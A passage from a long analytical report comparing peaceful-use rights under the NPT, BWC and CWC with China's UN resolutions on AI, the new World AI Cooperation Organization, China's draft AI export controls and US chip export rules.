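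Each deal can also affect the terms other states seek. The Emirates renounced enrichment outright, and seventeen years later Saudi Arabia obtained a path to it by refusing to do the same. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) warns that other states may now seek enrichment and reject the additional protocol in their own agreements. The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) adds that existing partners might have a right to renegotiate, and that Iran would use Saudi enrichment as an argument in its own talks. The Emirates have the clearest basis for reopening their agreement because the 2009 minute entitles them to consultations, though it does not oblige the United States to agree to a change.

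## Peaceful-use claims in chemistry, biology and at the General Assembly

Importing countries have claimed similar rights, and made similar complaints about exporters, under two later treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened for signature in 1972, bans germ and toxin weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), opened in 1993, bans chemical weapons. Almost every state belongs to both. Unlike the NPT, neither treaty lets a privileged group of states keep the weapons, so their peaceful-use clauses are hard to describe as compensation for an unequal bargain. Governments wanted the clauses anyway, because the same germs, chemicals and equipment are useful in medicine, farming and industry.

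### Articles X and XI compared with Article IV

Article X of the BWC repeats the second paragraph of Article IV almost word for word. Parties "undertake to facilitate" the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, and have a right to take part in it. Those able to help "shall also cooperate in contributing" to further work, such as preventing disease. American officials had chosen that wording for Article IV in 1967 to avoid a "duty to contribute", and it is no stronger in the BWC.

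The freedom to develop biology follows from Article I of the BWC, not from Article X, which declares no such right. Article I bans biological agents and toxins only "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but no more than the testing justifies.

Article XI of the CWC is more detailed. It gives parties the right to research, develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer and use chemicals, subject to the rest of the convention, and it repeats the promise of exchange. Paragraph 2(c) also bars parties from maintaining restrictions among themselves that impede peaceful trade in chemistry and are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" in the convention. Article IV has no equivalent rule.

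| | NPT, Article IV | BWC, Article X | CWC, Article XI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to develop | "Inalienable right" to research, production and use | Not stated, but implied by Article I | Right to research, develop, produce and use chemicals |
| Entitlement to supply | Parties "undertake to facilitate" exchange, and those able to help "shall also co-operate" | Nearly the same words | The same promise of exchange, but no clause on helping with development |
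| Limits on what other parties may restrict | None | Parties must apply the convention so as to avoid hampering development and cooperation | The same, plus the ban on incompatible trade restrictions |

The ban on incompatible restrictions gives an importing state more than a freedom to develop but less than a right to be supplied. Suppose a German company wants to sell a reaction vessel to an Iranian pesticide factory and the German government refuses the export licence. Iran could challenge that refusal under paragraph 2(c), but it could not have forced the company to sell if the company had been unwilling.

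The CWC also sets numerical limits, which the NPT does not. A party may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as sarin, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. No party can plausibly claim that Article XI overrides that limit, because the right is expressly subject to the convention's other provisions. Unlike Article IV of the NPT, neither Article X nor Article XI contains the word "inalienable".

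### The quarrel over the Australia Group

In 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons against Iran in its war with Iraq. Iraq had obtained many of the ingredients through ordinary trade with Western companies. Australia proposed that exporting countries coordinate their controls, and fifteen governments met in Brussels in June 1985. They formed the Australia Group, which now has 43 members, including the European Union. The group extended its controls to biological materials and equipment in the early 1990s.

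Like the nuclear suppliers, its members agree on lists of goods that need an export licence and share information about refusals, but they are not legally bound to do so. They also consult before approving a sale that another member has turned down.

Its lists go beyond the CWC's. The group controls sodium cyanide, which gold mines and metal-plating workshops use and the convention does not list. It also controls corrosion-resistant reaction vessels and large fermenters, whereas the convention's lists contain no equipment.

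Iran is the Australia Group's most persistent critic. Iranian soldiers were among the victims of the attacks that prompted the group's creation. Cuba and Pakistan have also objected to the group. India criticised such groups as discriminatory for years before joining this one in January 2018.

The critics' legal case is strongest in chemistry. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectors and its own trade rules, which forbid or restrict exports of listed chemicals to states outside the convention. Article XI also bars parties from using the convention "as grounds for applying any measures" that it neither provides for nor permits. The critics argue from these provisions that a group of parties cannot draw up a longer list and apply it to other parties in good standing.

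Members of the group reply that the convention obliges them to control exports. Each party promises never to help anyone, in any way, to make chemical weapons. The convention's ban covers every toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including those on no list, so a government that knowingly lets sodium cyanide go to a weapons programme breaks its promise. Article III of the BWC similarly forbids parties to transfer biological weapons, or the agents for them, to "any recipient whatsoever". Security Council resolution 1540 went further in 2004 and required all states to maintain effective export controls on materials related to weapons of mass destruction. However, the resolution also provides that it does not alter states' rights under the NPT, the BWC or the CWC.

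The members are right that they may require licences for goods that are not on any treaty list. Article XI forbids only restrictions that are incompatible with the convention's obligations, and keeping a dangerous chemical out of a weapons programme is compatible with them. It is harder to defend refusing a buyer on undisclosed suspicions when inspectors have found no fault with that buyer.

An old promise also weakens the members' position. In August 1992, as delegates in Geneva finished negotiating the CWC, Australia announced on the group's behalf that members would review their controls, with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied with the convention. The announcement was meant to reassure developing countries about Article XI. More than thirty years later, the group still has its common lists. Members can point out that they promised only a review with that aim, and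 only for states in full compliance. But each exporter decides for itself which states fully comply, so an importer has little way to make the group keep its promise.

In biology the exporters have a better practical reason for caution, because the BWC has no inspectors and a state cannot point to a clean inspection record as it can under the NPT or the CWC. From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the BWC, along with provisions on cooperation under Article X. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. It was also concerned that the protocol would weaken export controls. Even if the Americans were right about the draft, their decision left importers with no agreed way to show that their work in biology was peaceful.

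### What the talks on Articles X and XI have produced

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the CWC's inspections, has long trained chemists from developing countries and supported their laboratories. In 2011 its member states agreed on a framework for fully implementing Article XI. The framework encourages training, research and contacts between scientists, but does not settle whether the Australia Group's controls are lawful. In 2023 the OPCW opened a centre for chemistry and technology near The Hague, which has given it more room for training courses.

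Progress in biology has been slower. BWC parties agreed in 2011 to set up a database where states could offer or request help. In 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the convention and asked it, among other things, to design a mechanism for cooperation under Article X. The group met through 2023 and 2024 without adopting one.

The Non-Aligned Movement has wanted such a mechanism to include a procedure for disputes over refused exports. Western governments have resisted this because it would let other states review their licensing decisions. They have been much more willing to pay for training. Developing countries have therefore received some real assistance under both articles but have gained no say over export licences.

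### China takes the claim to the General Assembly

In 2021 China took the complaint to the General Assembly, where exporters of sensitive technology are a minority. That November, Huang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the Chinese representative had drawn attention to the "abuse" of export controls. Two months earlier, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia had announced the AUKUS partnership, under which Australia would receive nuclear-powered submarines. One observer quoted in the report called the arrangement "a typical non-peaceful military exchange".

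China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 sponsors, including Cuba, Pakistan, Russia and Syria. Four of them (Belarus, China, Kazakhstan and Russia) belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so not all the sponsors were states that supplier groups had shut out.

The Assembly adopted the text on 24 December 2021 as resolution 76/234, the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). It has four operative paragraphs:

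- The Assembly urges states to take practical steps towards peaceful cooperation while still meeting their non-proliferation obligations, and especially "not to maintain any restrictions incompatible with the obligations undertaken".
- It asks the secretary-general to collect states' views, including on which export restrictions are undue and how to balance non-proliferation with peaceful uses.
- It asks him to report those views at the next session.
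- It puts the subject on that session's agenda.

The Assembly uses bolder language in the preamble, where it recognises an "inalienable right of all States" to exchange equipment, materials and information as fully as possible for peaceful purposes, subject to their international obligations. It also notes "with concern" that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries persist.

China assembled the wording of resolution 76/234 from existing treaties but changed its meaning. In Article IV of the NPT, "inalienable" describes the right to develop nuclear energy, and the promise of exchange comes in a separate paragraph. The resolution applies "inalienable" to the exchange. It also extends the right to peaceful technology in general and to "all States", whether or not they have joined a treaty. This sounds like a stronger entitlement to supply than Article IV contains, but the resolution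 commits no one to supply anything because it omits the words "undertake to facilitate", which give other parties a duty in all three treaties.

The extension to all states is hard to reconcile with the Non-Aligned Movement's call to ban nuclear transfers to states outside the NPT whose facilities are not under safeguards. Pakistan, which belongs to the movement but has never joined the NPT, co-sponsored the resolution.

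### The votes

The Assembly adopted further versions on 7 December 2022, in 2024, and on 3 December 2026. Its record lists the 2021 vote. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024*, compiled by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the United Nations, lists the votes for 2024.

| Vote in the General Assembly | For | Against | Abstaining |
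|---|---|---|---|
| Whole resolution, 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| Whole resolution, 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 |
| Second operative paragraph alone, 2024 | 96 | 54 | 16 |

In 2021 more states opposed the resolution or abstained than supported it, but it passed because abstentions do not count toward the majority. China had borrowed much of the resolution's language from the Non-Aligned Movement, yet at least 40 of the movement's roughly 120 members did not vote for it.

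By 2024, 27 more states voted in favour. Eight fewer states abstained and 19 more took part, which accounts for the whole increase. The number of opponents remained at 53, so China had persuaded states that had previously abstained or been absent.

India was an awkward case for China because it belongs to both the Non-Aligned Movement and the Australia Group. In 2024 India joined the United States and the United Kingdom in requesting votes on the text or parts of it.

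China's foreign ministry said the 2026 resolution had passed with a high number of votes, according to Xinhua, but gave no count.

### The objections

The United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports* records the opponents' case in the November 2022 debate. The Czech Republic, speaking for the European Union, said that the resolution presented export controls as conflicting with peaceful use, whereas exporters need them to trade with confidence. It added that the supplier groups use non-discriminatory criteria that any state can adopt. Japan feared that the resolution would undermine effective controls, and Canada saw no benefit in creating a new non-proliferation system.

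The opponents relied heavily on the secretary-general's report of that year. The European Union said it found no evidence of excessive controls. The American delegate said his delegation had reviewed every country's submission and found no example of the non-proliferation system hampering economic development, and that half the submissions disagreed with the resolution's premise.

China drew the opposite conclusion from the same report. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024) says that the report listed many specific examples of undue restrictions. Both sides read too much into the report, because the Assembly had asked the secretary-general only to collect governments' views, not to investigate refused licences. A lack of findings in such a report does not show that controls are harmless, nor does a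 government's complaint in it show that a refusal was unjustified.

In the working paper, China also responded to an argument, which it attributed to "a certain country", that export controls affect less than 1% of world trade and that officials refuse only a single-digit percentage of applications. China replied that the 1% consists of the most advanced equipment, which poorer countries need to catch up. This is a fair point, because a product's share of world trade is a poor measure of how much a country needs it. China also asserted that most refused applications come from developing countries, but gave no figures.

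Elsewhere in the paper, China conceded that states "have the sovereignty to control dual use equipment, materials and technologies as necessary", and said that the resolution would not undermine the existing supplier groups. It quoted the groups' assurances, including the Australia Group's statement that its guidelines are not meant to impede chemical or biological trade. On this account, China objects to how governments use export controls, not to the controls themselves. It accused the same unnamed country of wanting to rebuild CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted exports to communist states during the Cold War.

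### Whether the resolution creates a right

China wants the resolution to affirm a general right. The working paper denies that this right is "a byproduct" of meeting non-proliferation obligations, and describes it as something all states need to realise their right to development. If so, a state would not have to give up any weapon to have this right. China also called participation in making non-proliferation and export-control rules an "inalienable right".

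The adopted text does much less. General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations, and this one mentions the right only in its preamble. Its operative request about restrictions is nearly circular because it asks states not to maintain restrictions that violate their existing obligations. A government that believes its controls are lawful can vote for that request without changing them. The 2026 version appears to make the same request. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the foreign ministry said the new version urges states to avoid restrictive measures inconsistent with their international obligations.

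Repeated resolutions can help show that states accept a rule as law. But in 1996 the International Court of Justice gave limited weight to resolutions against nuclear weapons that had passed with substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. The peaceful-uses resolution has the same weakness, and the states that would have to share their technology are prominent among its opponents.

China has gained a place to discuss export controls where every state has a vote, which supplier groups do not offer. In its 2024 draft, China tried to build on this by suggesting that states formulate "guiding principles as appropriate". Such principles could give importers a common standard for judging refusals. Without them, the resolution is mainly a request for discussion.

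Neither Resolution 76/234 nor China's 2024 working paper mentions AI. The resolution names nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, but its description of the technology that states should share is broad enough to include computer chips. The working paper does list electronics and communications among the fields in which countries need access. In an October 2025 statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs treated military AI and the peaceful-uses resolution as separate subjects.

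By December 2026 China was connecting them. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the fourth resolution and said that AI and other emerging technologies were developing quickly while the technology gap between rich and poor countries widened. Xinhua reported that he also condemned the abuse of export controls and the building of a technological "iron curtain".

China has a harder time applying the resolution's wording to AI than to chemistry. When an exporter refuses to sell a chemical, the buyer can argue that the refusal is incompatible with Article XI. No comparable treaty obliges states to exchange AI chips or models, so a government that restricts them can reply that it has no such obligation, unless the buyer can find one in trade law or another agreement.

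## China's United Nations resolution on AI capacity-building

Since 2023 China has been gathering support for the view that every country has a right to develop AI. President Xi Jinping first announced this position in Beijing on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China. The full text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), states that countries of any size or political system should have "equal rights to develop and use AI".

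The Initiative also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and barriers created through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The ministry is complaining about exporters here, but it does not claim an entitlement to supply. On sharing, it calls only for collaboration, knowledge exchange and open-source releases. It claims that states are free to develop AI, and that other states have something like the duty Kelsen described not to interfere.

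This right is wider than the one in Article IV of the NPT because it is not confined to peaceful purposes. On military AI, the Initiative calls only for a "prudent and responsible attitude" from governments. But "equal" is weaker than "inalienable", since it only concerns how one state's rights compare with another's. A universal ban on the largest training runs would leave all countries with equal rights. China could use the Initiative to object to a rule that let today's leading countries continue but barred newcomers, as President Bush proposed for enrichment in 2004. It would have much less basis to object to a limit that also bound the United States.

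The United Nations circulated the Initiative as a General Assembly document, and China (2025) submitted it again to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025. Circulating a document commits only its author, so China needed a resolution to show that other governments agreed.

### What the Assembly agreed in July 2024

The General Assembly adopted China's resolution 78/311 on 1 July 2024. It concerns capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use a technology. When introducing the resolution, China's representative argued that developing countries were not getting the full economic benefit of AI, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024).

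Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) counts more than 140 co-sponsors, and the United States also supported the text. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) describes over 140 countries as "saying yes" after four rounds of consultations, but the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which means no government objected strongly enough to ask for one. This is good evidence that every government could accept the text, but weaker evidence that they all interpret it as China does.

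The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) mentions human rights and intellectual property rights, but no rights held by states. The Assembly came closest to the Initiative's claim in the preamble, where it emphasised that member states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI, "while respecting intellectual property rights". In 2023 China had asked for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules", but the resolution includes only equal opportunities. A company that keeps its model secret can also say that it is exercising its intellectual property rights.

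On supply, the Assembly only "encourages" developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so", to cooperate more, including through "the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms". Article IV also refers to parties in a position to help, but under the NPT they "shall" cooperate. Under the resolution, the owner of the technology must agree to the terms and can therefore refuse.

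The most useful clause for China is paragraph 6, in which the Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" at every stage of an AI system's life. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used it immediately when reporters asked him about planned American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, replying that these did not fit with an inclusive business environment. But an American company shut out of the Chinese market could cite the same clause. The clause covers only systems that are "safe, secure and trustworthy", so a government that distrusts a foreign model has a reason to exclude it.

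In the preamble the Assembly also noted its concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI development. China presumably had American sanctions in mind. But a government that considers its export controls lawful can accept this sentence without changing them, just as it can accept the similar request in China's peaceful-uses resolutions.

The barriers in the resolution are mostly poverty, distance and missing power lines, whereas those in the 2023 Initiative were created by other governments. The resolution's paragraph on "barriers" is about those that people face, including women, people with disabilities, Indigenous Peoples and people in remote areas. Another paragraph asks states to "lift obstacles" by widening access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) summarises the resolution as encouraging various bodies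 to reduce technology barriers, which is true only in this limited sense.

### The American resolution of March 2024

The Assembly had adopted an American text on AI three months earlier, on 21 March 2024, also without a vote. China was one of its more than 120 co-sponsors. In that text, resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the Assembly resolved to bridge the AI divides "between and within countries" and to promote safe systems that would speed up progress on the UN's development goals. China's resolution opens with the same commitment to bridging divides.

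The American and Chinese resolutions differ mainly in emphasis. The summary of the American one in AGORA's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, mentions regulatory frameworks, human rights and data governance as well as capacity-building. The American text also asks states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. It deals largely with what AI systems should be like, and China's with which countries get to have them, so neither government had to give up much to support the other's resolution.

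The peaceful-uses resolutions that China obtained from the Assembly assert an "inalienable right" to exchange technology, and many states voted against them. China's Resolution 78/311 asserts no such right and met no opposition. The comparison suggests that consensus required leaving out the right, although the published text does not show whether China ever proposed including it.

### The action plan, BRICS and the Group of 77

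China's next major statement, the *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), came from the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The plan opens by describing AI as a potential "international public product". Economists call a good public if one person's use leaves just as much for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A model that anyone can download comes close to meeting this definition, but the chips needed to train one do not, because a chip in one country's data centre is unavailable to every other country.

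At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new organisation to prevent this.

China was partly repeating what developing countries had already said. In September 2023, a month before Xi announced the Initiative, the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, met with China in Havana. Their declaration rejected "technological monopolies" and called for a non-discriminatory environment for scientific and technological development. China applied much the same language to AI that the declaration had used for technology in general.

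BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Its leaders wanted the United Nations at the centre of global rules, better access for poorer countries, and respect for digital sovereignty, meaning each state's authority to regulate AI at home. This authority is different from freedom to build AI, and a government may want the authority because it does not expect to have that freedom.

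### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li's proposal became a treaty within a year. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also names Brazil, Belarus, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, and reports 10 African and 12 Asian members.

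Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, Xinhua was reporting 38 founding members.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, goes through the agreement article by article. By his account, Article 2 gives the organisation four purposes:

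- to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way that makes it available to all;
- to expand cooperation and jointly establish an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing AI;
- to bridge the AI divide by making AI technologies and services more accessible;
- to deal with AI's risks together and promote safe and trustworthy systems.

The clause on a non-discriminatory environment is the closest of these to the 2023 Initiative. It is broader than the matching clause in resolution 78/311 because it covers the development of AI as well as business. But it states an aim of the organisation, which members promise to achieve together. None of the four purposes gives a state an equal right to develop AI or forbids another state from restricting exports.

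Article 3 confines the organisation to civilian AI. Its listed functions are to support capacity-building and open-source work, coordinate members' rules and technical standards, and run a platform that matches members' needs with what others can supply. The platform can help buyers find willing sellers, but it does not help a buyer whom every seller has refused.

WAICO membership is open to all states, subject to the Council's approval, and Magliveras finds no other criteria. Supplier groups, by contrast, admit states that already control their exports. Every WAICO member sits on the Council, which decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by two-thirds of those voting, with at least two-thirds of the members present. If all 38 founders join, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of those 26 could carry a decision.

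Magliveras thinks such a body could one day adopt binding principles on AI and that the UN would find them hard to ignore. That is possible, but the functions he lists, to "align and coordinate" policies and build consensus, sound more like those of a forum than a regulator.

He also points out that the agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect, so WAICO could start work with three members. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, and three days later China's foreign ministry described China as the first state to ratify.

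WAICO's position outside the UN is a little awkward for China, which in 2023 supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution for AI. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO is independent of the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. In China Economic Net's *New AI initiatives create 'window of opportunity' for developing countries* (2026), Jason Slater of the UN's industrial development agency predicts that UN bodies will partner with WAICO, then adds, "We will observe, we will wait and see."

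China also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. If it divided them evenly among the more than 130 countries of the Group of 77, each would get seven or eight a year.

### What developing states asked for in September 2026

AI was a leading subject at the UN's annual high-level meetings in New York that September. Khalilur Rahman, Bangladesh's foreign minister, counted 128 delegations that had raised it, up from 5 four years earlier. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News, describes the main complaints.

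Much of the discussion concerned access. The World Bank has said that AI could bring developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they fix gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund is far more cautious and estimates that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years. On either estimate, a country without reliable power or internet access misses the gain, even if no exporter refuses it anything. Guterres had said in Shanghai in July that a third of humanity was still offline, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). He promised proposals for a Global Fund for AI.

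Governments also wanted a say in making the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing nations should not simply receive standards they had no adequate part in making. Rahman, who chaired the session, asked who designs AI, who benefits from it, who bears its risks and who answers for the harm. Guterres supported an equal voice for developing countries. Their demand resembles the Non-Aligned Movement's complaint about how nuclear suppliers made their rules.

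Freedom to build frontier models was much less prominent. Wagner came closest to raising it when she said that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technology designed elsewhere. María Fernanda Espinosa, a former president of the General Assembly, argued similarly in China Daily on 8 September that these countries should become producers, innovators and rule-makers. But she wanted them to produce using affordable computing power, skilled people, well-governed data and open models that they could adapt to their own languages. Guterres likewise spoke of tools for building systems from a country's own data and expertise. A government can have all of these without training a model on the scale of the leading laboratories' largest runs.

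One reason for the silence is that few of these countries could pay for a frontier training run. Another is that nobody had yet forbidden them to try. In the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and others asked for a peaceful-use clause because a treaty under negotiation seemed to threaten their industries. No comparable treaty threatens Congo's or Bangladesh's AI industry, so their silence in 2026 is poor evidence of what they would demand if there were one.

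### China's draft controls on 23 AI technologies

On 16 October 2026, less than a month after those meetings, China proposed to restrict exports of its own AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) explains that the draft adds 40 technologies to an official catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The prohibited exports would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence, essential infrastructure or central government work.

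The draft controls would apply when a company deploys a model abroad that contains restricted technology. They would not apply when foreign customers use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the supplier's computers. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports.

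Exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft controls appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

Chinese officials gave several reasons for the proposed revision to export controls. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) cites national security, the protection of core technologies and a continued commitment to openness. The commerce ministry added that it wanted to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine management not directed at any particular country.

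Western exporters have defended their controls on chemicals and nuclear equipment in nearly the same terms. The analysts quoted by Global Times said China now needs such arguments because it used to rely on imported technology and today also exports its own. India went through a similar change when it joined the Australia Group. The analysts also said that companies can still export restricted technologies if they follow the rules, but this does not apply to the 14 technologies whose export China would prohibit.

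China can fairly argue that it has not contradicted itself. In its 2024 working paper on peaceful uses, it accepted that states may control dual-use technology, and in the Initiative it objects to exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures", not to every export licence. A list that names no target country is easier to defend on those terms than rules aimed at one rival, though licensing officials could still treat buyers differently in practice.

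The draft is harder to reconcile with China's promise to help other countries develop AI. A Congolese company that reaches a Chinese model through an API can use it, but cannot take it apart, retrain it freely or keep it running if the supplier cuts off access. Nuclear suppliers offer a similar arrangement when they sell reactor fuel, or a "black box" enrichment plant, but keep the centrifuge designs. The customer benefits but does not acquire the technology, and so remains the "mere user" that Wagner complained about.

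The exemption for open releases partly addresses this problem. Anyone who already has a published Chinese model can keep running and modifying it, and no ministry can recall the copies. But the exemption covers only what is already public. If simplified licensing still requires a company to get a licence before publishing its next model, officials could refuse the licence when a model is too valuable or too dangerous to give away. Developing countries would then keep the older models but could not be sure of getting new ones.

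### The American objection and China's reply

The Trump administration objects to the UN's AI agenda as a whole. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. The administration's AI plan, published three days before China's in July 2025, proposed to counter Chinese influence in the bodies that set standards. In July 2026, at the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, TNW reports. In September, as other leaders were asking for common rules, Trump called concerns about AI's risks a "hoax".

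China replied in Geneva that its cheap, open models were a public good that could narrow inequality between countries. Its foreign ministry has since said that WAICO will focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, so that all of them benefit.

The objection to regulation is weak against resolution 78/311, which restricts no laboratory and which the United States supported in 2024. It applies better to WAICO, whose functions include coordinating governance rules and technical standards. If dozens of governments adopted standards that China had shaped, American companies would have to meet them to sell in those countries. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China had been "making inroads" with Southeast Asian countries through capacity-building, which might make them more receptive to such standards. China's reply is a good answer to the question of what poorer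 countries get from each of the two powers, but it does not address the concern about standards.

The United States and China disagree less about the freedom to develop AI than their speeches suggest. The United States resists international limits on its companies, and China claims that every country has an equal right to develop AI. Either position would leave both countries free to train larger models.

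### How close this comes to an Article IV for AI

| Text | Legal force | On developing the technology | On sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article IV | Binding treaty | "Inalienable right", for peaceful purposes | Parties "undertake to facilitate" exchange |
| Chinese Initiative, 2023 | Policy of one government | "Equal rights" | A call for shared knowledge and open-source releases |
| Resolution 78/311, 2024 | Recommendation | "Equal opportunities", in the preamble | Encourages transfer "on mutually agreed terms" |
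| WAICO agreement, 2026 | Treaty that takes effect after three ratifications | A "non-discriminatory environment" | Promotes access and matches needs with suppliers |

The Initiative has the strongest language on rights but is not binding. Resolution 78/311 has the widest support and refers to opportunities instead of rights. The WAICO agreement will bind its members, but the United States, which controls much of the supply of advanced chips, is not one of them. None of these texts combines what makes Article IV valuable to a state like Iran: a declared right, legal force and the signatures of the main suppliers.

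These texts also differ from Article IV in purpose. Paragraph 1 of Article IV protects a right from the restrictions in the rest of the NPT. No worldwide treaty restricts the development of civilian AI, so such a clause would have nothing to protect the right from yet. Governments that want one would have to ask for it when somebody proposes a limit. China and its partners could then draw on the Initiative's "equal rights" and WAICO's "non-discriminatory environment", as Mexico apparently drew on a regional treaty in 1967.

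## Controls on AI chips and how states contest them

Researchers have proposed treaties to limit AI chips, but no such treaty exists. American export law is the main limit on other states' frontier AI. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them. The United States claims authority over these chips even if they never enter its territory, because their makers use American technology.

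### Sales to China since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, began requiring a licence to send the best AI chips to China, with applications to be refused by default. The rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800, which matched the arithmetic speed of its leading H100 chip but had slower links. A year later BIS removed link speed from the criteria, so the H800 needed a licence too. BIS also extended the requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. It confirmed in May 2026 that this extension still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

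BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The Trump administration has since relaxed part of the ban. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that since 15 January 2026 officials have decided case by case whether to license sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. According to the Federal Register notice, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

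According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exporter must also show that the total TPP going to China will not exceed half of what goes to American customers. This cap rises with American sales, so it protects an American lead regardless of what the two countries are building, and is not tied to any level of computing power that the United States considers dangerous.

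### The diffusion rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended export licensing to the whole world. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, exporters needed a licence to send abroad advanced chips or the weights (the internal numbers) of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule's exceptions divided countries into three groups, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes as allies, capped countries and adversaries.

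| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | 18, including Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom | No national cap |
| Capped countries | About 120, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s |
| Adversaries | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and others | Licence normally refused |

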